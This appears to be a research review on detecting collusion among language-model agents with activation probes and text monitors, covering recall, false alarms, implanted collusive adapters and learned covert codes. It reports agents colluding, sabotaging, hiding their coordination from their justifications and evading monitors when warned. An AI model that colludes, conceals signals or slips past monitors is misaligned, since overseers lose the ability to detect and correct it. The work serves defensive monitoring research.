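When used as a monitor, the decision probe at first caught only 19% of collusion attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Adding honest groups without a collusion brief to its training data raised this to 30%, and adding agents who had freely chosen whether to coordinate honestly raised it to 45%. Training on more joiners did not help the intermediate version, whose recall was 32% with 214 joiners and 30% with all 1,802.

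The number of correct alarms also depends on how common collusion is. If a share π of episodes is collusive, the monitor has recall r, and it raises false alarms on a share f of the other episodes, then the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose 100 of 100,000 episodes are collusive. With r = 0.45 and f = 0.01, the decision probe detects 45 of them and raises false alarms on 999 of the remaining 99,900. Only 45 of its 1,044 alarms, or 4.3%, are correct.

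Better recall would only slightly raise the share of alarms that are right. With the 86% recall of the probe that mainly responds to the brief, that share would be 7.9%. Reducing false alarms matters much more. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the decision probe caught 24% of attempts, so about 19% of its alarms would be right, though it would miss 76 of the 100 collusive episodes. The threshold for that rate is uncertain, because Mohsin and Rahman set it using 3,894 negative episodes, only about four of which were false alarms.

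These rates could be better or worse in practice. In the main test set, 1,200 of the 1,900 negative episodes were designed to resemble collusion in some way, so ordinary work might cause fewer false alarms. But a threshold may not carry over to new tasks. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the brief-detecting probe between committees and code reviews without adjusting its threshold, the false-alarm rate rose from the intended 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. They suggest resetting the threshold on honest episodes from the new task, which requires no examples of collusion.

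### Votes, message length and public positions

Some of the easiest ways to score well do not use activations. Mohsin and Rahman count an attempt as successful if every colluder votes for the target, so after the vote, a rule that flags any episode containing a vote for the target reaches an AUROC of 0.990 on successful attempts. The rule cannot be applied before the vote. The scores of two language models that judged the transcripts also fell from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it. For this reason, the other monitoring results use scores from before the vote and include failed attempts.

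A classifier given only the length and number of an agent's messages, the speaking order and the size of the committee separated colluders from ordinary members with an AUROC of 0.883, but its AUROC for separating colluders from decliners was 0.542, close to chance. A probe that distinguishes colluders from agents without a brief may therefore be detecting little more than the brief's effect on how much agents write.

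Mohsin and Rahman also measured how much a monitor could learn from the agents' public positions. They used another model to label which option each message argued for, and its labels matched the majority of three people on 97% of a sample. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. A classifier that used every member's position in every round caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate, while the brief-detecting probe caught 86%. Most of that gap comes from the probe's access to information missing from the public discussion, so it is not evidence that text monitors interpret messages poorly.

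Mohsin and Rahman call this classifier an upper bound on what a reader of the public record could do, but the bound applies only to readers that rely on positions. A classifier based on the words of the messages detected 20%, and one of the language-model judges detected 25%. The public text therefore contains clues other than the option each agent supports. These clues may also help explain how the decision probe reached 0.73 without the brief.

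### Erasing and adding the direction

Mohsin and Rahman next tested whether the model uses the direction the probe found. When they erased it from the colluders' activations during writing, collusion's success rate fell from 0.41 to 0.26. When they erased a random direction instead, the rate was 0.43. Adding the probe's direction to decliners' activations did not make them collude, even at strengths that garbled their text.

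They suggest that the direction represents an active collusive goal, which the model uses when it colludes but is not enough to cause collusion. The results also fit a simpler account, in which the direction carries some of the brief's content. Erasing it would then make the colluders worse at following their instructions. Adding it to decliners would have little effect, because they already have the brief and their note still tells them to refuse.

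The random direction is a weak control for the same reason as the random word pairs in the card-counting experiment. When Mohsin and Rahman scored the texts again, the probe still flagged every edited episode, even though successful collusion had fallen.

When the experimenters told all agents that a monitor was watching their messages and activations, recall fell from 0.87 to 0.71 at the same threshold. It fell to 0.55 when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor.

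### The same controls for a receiver

A study of a receiver could use the equivalent of a decliner: an agent that knows the code but takes no part in the collusion. It would also need the same agents to read messages without a signal. In Denamganaï's market, for example, the receiver could read remarks that begin with S or L and equivalent remarks that begin with another letter. Together, the two controls give four conditions, and the pattern of scores across them would depend on what the probe detects:

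| What the probe detects | Takes part, coded text | Takes part, uncoded text | Declines, coded text | Declines, uncoded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the code | High | High | High | High |
| Willingness to collude | High | High | Low | Low |
| Recognition of the signal | High | Low | High | Low |
| Decision to act on the signal | High | Low | Low | Low |

A study that compared only active colluders with honest agents would rely on the first column, which cannot distinguish these possibilities. Odd wording in the coded remarks could also produce the pattern for recognition, so the experiment still needs the uninformed reader from the four-cell test. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on a receiver's activations.

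An agent that refuses to collude might also stop looking for signals, so a low probe score on coded text could mean either that the agent did not recognise the signal or that the probe missed its recognition. To check, the experimenters could ask the agent in a separate run what its partner's remark meant, much as Molinari and Bettineschi asked their receiver for the count. If the agent can answer despite a low score in the original run, either the probe missed its recognition of the signal or the agent decoded the remark only when asked.

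The free-choice design would give every receiver the same code and the same freedom to refuse, with no special note for decliners. The experimenters would record the activations while the receiver read the remark, before it had announced any decision. They would also have to record the score before the receiver chose its price or bet, and match coded and uncoded remarks in length and position.

Removing the brief is less useful here because a receiver that gets its code from the brief can't decode the message without it. The probe's score could then fall whether the probe detects exposure to the brief or recognition of the signal. Replacing the code with a different one, as already suggested for the four-cell test, would be a better comparison.

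Finally, some receivers should use a code for an honest purpose, such as a phrase that tells a colleague to check a calculation. These receivers would recognise a signal without colluding. The AcMAS-style detector flagged a high share of honest coordinators, which suggests that a monitor could easily confuse honest signalling with collusion.

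## Collusion without an instruction in the prompt

The decliners showed that a probe can raise an alarm merely because an agent has received a brief. An agent might also collude without a brief, because its training gave it the goal or because collusion seemed useful at the time. Researchers have tested probes on both kinds of agent, but none of these agents had to recognise a covert signal, so the results concern detecting collusion in general.

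### A goal trained into the weights

Mohsin and Rahman trained two adapters for the model in their committees. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. They trained the implanted adapter to reproduce what colluders had written while acting on their brief, but with the brief deleted from the context. They trained the honest adapter in the same way on honest coordinators' replies.

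The implanted adapter and the honest adapter were both trained on 40 of the 50 committee scenarios. In the other ten, every agent received the same honest prompt, and some also received a neutral invitation to a private channel. The agents ran with one of the two adapters or with none. In a pilot, agents with the implanted adapter voted for the target option 96% of the time, and the other agents never did.

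Mohsin and Rahman then applied the two probes from their main experiments, the decision probe and the one that had mostly detected the brief. They had trained both only on agents with instructions. The table gives the AUROCs for separating agents with the implanted adapter from agents in the other two conditions.

| Detector | Messages | Against honest adapter | Against no adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
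| Brief-detecting probe | All | 0.995 | 0.993 |
| Decision probe | All | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Classifier of public positions | All | 0.762 | 0.761 |
| Word-count classifier | All | 0.807 | 0.803 |
| Brief-detecting probe | Before any public sign | 0.991 | 0.987 |
| Decision probe | Before any public sign | 0.891 | 0.889 |
| Brief-detecting probe | Before any public or private sign | 0.970 | 0.956 |
| Decision probe | Before any public or private sign | 0.668 | 0.673 |

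The brief-detecting probe evidently responds to more than a brief. It also responds to more than open advocacy, because it still worked on the 474 messages that the implanted agents wrote before any of them had argued for the target in public. However, some had already argued for it in the private channel by then, and their own private messages were in their context. The last two rows exclude messages written after this private advocacy began. Only 133 messages from implanted agents remain, and the decision probe's error range includes chance. This fits the earlier suspicion that the decision probe mainly detects an agreement the agents have already written down.

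The 0.995 does not prove that the agents hold a collusive goal. The implanted adapter learned from replies by the same kind of colluders whose activations had trained the probe. The easiest way for the weights to reproduce those replies without the brief may be to recreate the internal state that the brief used to cause, in which case the probe is detecting a copy of the instruction's effect. The probe could also be responding to the style of the colluders' replies. Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge this, because the honest adapter controls for fine-tuning but not for the style of the training text. A third adapter trained on replies that sound like the colluders' but argue for the fair option could test this. If the probe also flagged agents with that adapter, it would be detecting style.

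The goal is also unusual. Without the brief, there was no motive for the adapter to learn, so it learned only to join partners in pushing the option that the evidence doesn't support. Mohsin and Rahman consider this closer to coordinated sabotage than to collusion with a motive.

Neither probe worked well as an alarm. At the threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, the brief-detecting probe flagged every episode with implanted agents, but also 21% of episodes with the honest adapter and 28% with no adapter. Fine-tuning can't be the main reason for these false alarms, because they were more common without it. The cause may be the combination of a private channel and no brief, which did not occur in the probe's training data. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the episodes with implanted agents.

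Because the brief-detecting probe ranked the agents almost perfectly, resetting its threshold on honest episodes would probably remove most of its false alarms. But an operator who suspects the model's weights can't assume that any of its episodes are honest. The operator would need another version of the model that is known to be clean, and the probe's scores on that version might not be comparable.

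### Collusion that nobody requested

The implanted agents had no instructions to collude, but they learned from agents that did. Rose and colleagues studied collusion that did not originate in instructions, partly to control for differences between the prompts of colluders and honest agents. They had already trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it scored near chance. But neither half had instructions to collude, so this result could not rule out that a collusion probe was detecting those instructions.

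Their first environment, Verdict, follows a design by Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026). Two agents must accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds, but a bug in the character count prevents them from sending enough information to check it properly. Sometimes they accept the work anyway. In 48 runs with Qwen3-32B, Rose and colleagues counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of the 480 rounds.

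They applied five detection methods fitted to instructed committees. Three use each agent's score along the direction that separates instructed colluders from honest agents. Peak Suspicion takes the highest score in the group, Deception Split subtracts the lower-scoring half's average from the higher-scoring half's, and the Asymmetry Probe combines the spread and average of the scores. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, without using that direction. Sorted Concatenation joins the agents' activations, ordered by score, and passes them to a classifier.

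| Method | Verdict | Exploit-Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.728 | 0.649 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.638 | 0.709 |
| Deception Split | 0.512 | 0.737 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.495 | 0.565 |
| Peak Suspicion | 0.490 | 0.554 |

On the instructed blackjack task, all five methods scored at least 0.99 with the same model. On Verdict, the three methods based on the learned direction did no better than guessing. Two of them rely on a contrast between colluders and honest agents, which may disappear when both agents collude. That can't explain the failure of the third, Peak Suspicion, which needs only one high score. The direction learned from instructed agents therefore doesn't seem to transfer to Verdict.

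Sorted Concatenation did better, but it may have been detecting how long the run had lasted rather than collusion. The context grows each round, so run length would be a useful signal if agents accept unchecked work more often in later rounds. Comparing only the same round across different runs would test this.

The labels are a bigger problem. Rose and colleagues define collusion as harmful action by at least two agents who have communicated, yet a Verdict round counts as collusive even if only one agent colludes. They also leave open whether the agents colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgement. If poor judgement explains most of the accepted work, a good collusion probe should score near chance on these labels.

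Claude Sonnet 5, acting as a judge, found that the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of the 229 collusive rounds. A monitor that relied on such statements would have missed nearly all the collusive rounds. But the same doubt applies to this figure, because agents that were simply careless would have had no coordination to mention.

Mohsin and Rahman tested their own probe on episodes released by Shi and colleagues and found almost the reverse. The probe had an AUROC of 0.50, while a word-count classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. The two results may be compatible. Rose and colleagues generated new episodes, and their judge looked for admissions in the agents' justifications and later reflections, whereas Mohsin and Rahman describe agents who colluded openly in their shared channel. Agents could make a deal in their messages and leave it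 out when they justify their verdicts. When agents discuss collusion openly, an operator would do better to read the messages than to rely on this probe.

The second environment, Exploit-Share, imitates part of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated on a message board. An agent may find a request for help on a shared board and post a solution there. Rose and colleagues ran the environment 1,152 times with groups of four gpt-oss-120b agents. At least two agents read the request in 153 runs, and across those runs only four agents posted a solution.

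With only four positive cases, the scores mean very little. Random guessing would give an AUROC with a standard error of about 0.15, so even the best result, 0.737, is within two standard errors of chance. Because it is the highest of five attempts, it is also more likely to be due to luck.

Deception Split's win is especially doubtful. Rose and colleagues fitted its direction to Qwen3-32B, whose activations have 5,120 entries, then cut it to 2,880 entries to fit gpt-oss-120b. An entry in one model need not correspond to the same entry in the other, so the shortened direction may be close to random in the new model. Rose and colleagues describe this experiment as exploratory.

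### A weak signal from the instruction itself

A probe can also perform poorly when the instruction is in the prompt. Before studying poisoned documents in a multi-agent pipeline, where each agent passes its work to the next, researchers ran a simpler experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took 200 prompts from NARCBench's committee scenarios, half of which contained an instruction to collude, and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token. Across nine layers, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.66. On scenarios not used in training, the average AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.63.

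The probes' probabilities were not useful either. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Always predicting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25, and the probes did slightly worse than that at every layer. Yet a word-count classifier clearly separated the two kinds of prompt, largely because only the collusion instructions named the option to push. The input therefore contained information that the probes did not recover well from the activations.

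The researchers suspect that related prompts in the training and test sets inflated the first scores. They also suggest that some agents labelled as colluders may have behaved just like honest ones, and conclude that a monitor needs to follow the agents' whole course of action.

However, the fall on new scenarios is weak evidence of inflation. Each scenario had only four prompts, so its AUROC could take just five values, and results varied greatly between scenarios. The standard error over 50 scenarios is therefore about 0.05, almost as large as the biggest fall.

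Model size and the point of measurement may matter more. Rose and colleagues reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the committee scenarios with models of 20 to 70 billion parameters, and they took the activations after each agent had written its message. In the smaller experiment, the model had not generated any of the text. A receiver reading its partner's remark is in a similar position, because it has to recognise the signal before it replies. A probe that works on agents while they argue for an option may therefore have much less to detect in a receiver that is still reading.

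### A code that was never put into words

Two agents could learn a shared code in training without either ever being instructed to use it, so the code would exist only in their weights. Rose and colleagues cite work by Mathew and colleagues (2024) in which simple forms of steganography emerged from badly specified training incentives. For example, if training rewards two sellers for their joint profit, one might learn that its partner's remarks about the weather tend to come before a high price, and raise its own price after reading such a remark.

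Some unprompted collusion doesn't need a code. Rose and colleagues also cite Fish and colleagues (2024), whose pricing agents reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. If agents do this just by reacting to each other's prices, a receiver has no covert signal to recognise.

A receiver that has learned a code in training combines features of the card counter and the sleeper agent. Its cue comes from a partner, but training has linked the cue to the response. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, an alarm that ran during the discussion caught 93% of collusion attempts at a threshold set for 1% false alarms, usually in the round when the brief arrived. With a learned code, no brief arrives during the conversation, so a probe that detects briefs would have nothing to detect.

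The implanted-goal test is some evidence that training can leave a detectable state. But an agent might remain in that state whatever its partner writes. A probe for the state would then help an operator identify a suspicious model, but not the moment when the model recognises a cue. A code learned through rewards might also produce a very different state from the one in agents trained to imitate instructed colluders.

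The four-cell test could still work, but it would need a different uninformed reader, because changing the prompt would not remove the code from the model's weights. The model from before training is a poor substitute, as it was for backdoors. A better choice would be a receiver from a second pair, trained separately on the same task with the same rewards. If the two pairs developed different codes, each receiver would be the informed reader for its own partner's remarks and the uninformed one for the other sender's. A single probe might work on both receivers because they would start from the same original model, but the experimenters would have to check this.

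The experimenters would also have to discover the codes. Molinari and Bettineschi could look up what the card counters had agreed, but perhaps nobody would know which remarks carry a learned signal. The experimenters could begin with Denamganaï's rewording test, then vary one feature at a time, such as the topic or the first word, until they found what the receiver responds to. They would need to know this before they could label messages by whether they contain the cue and test whether the receiver's activations distinguish the two groups.
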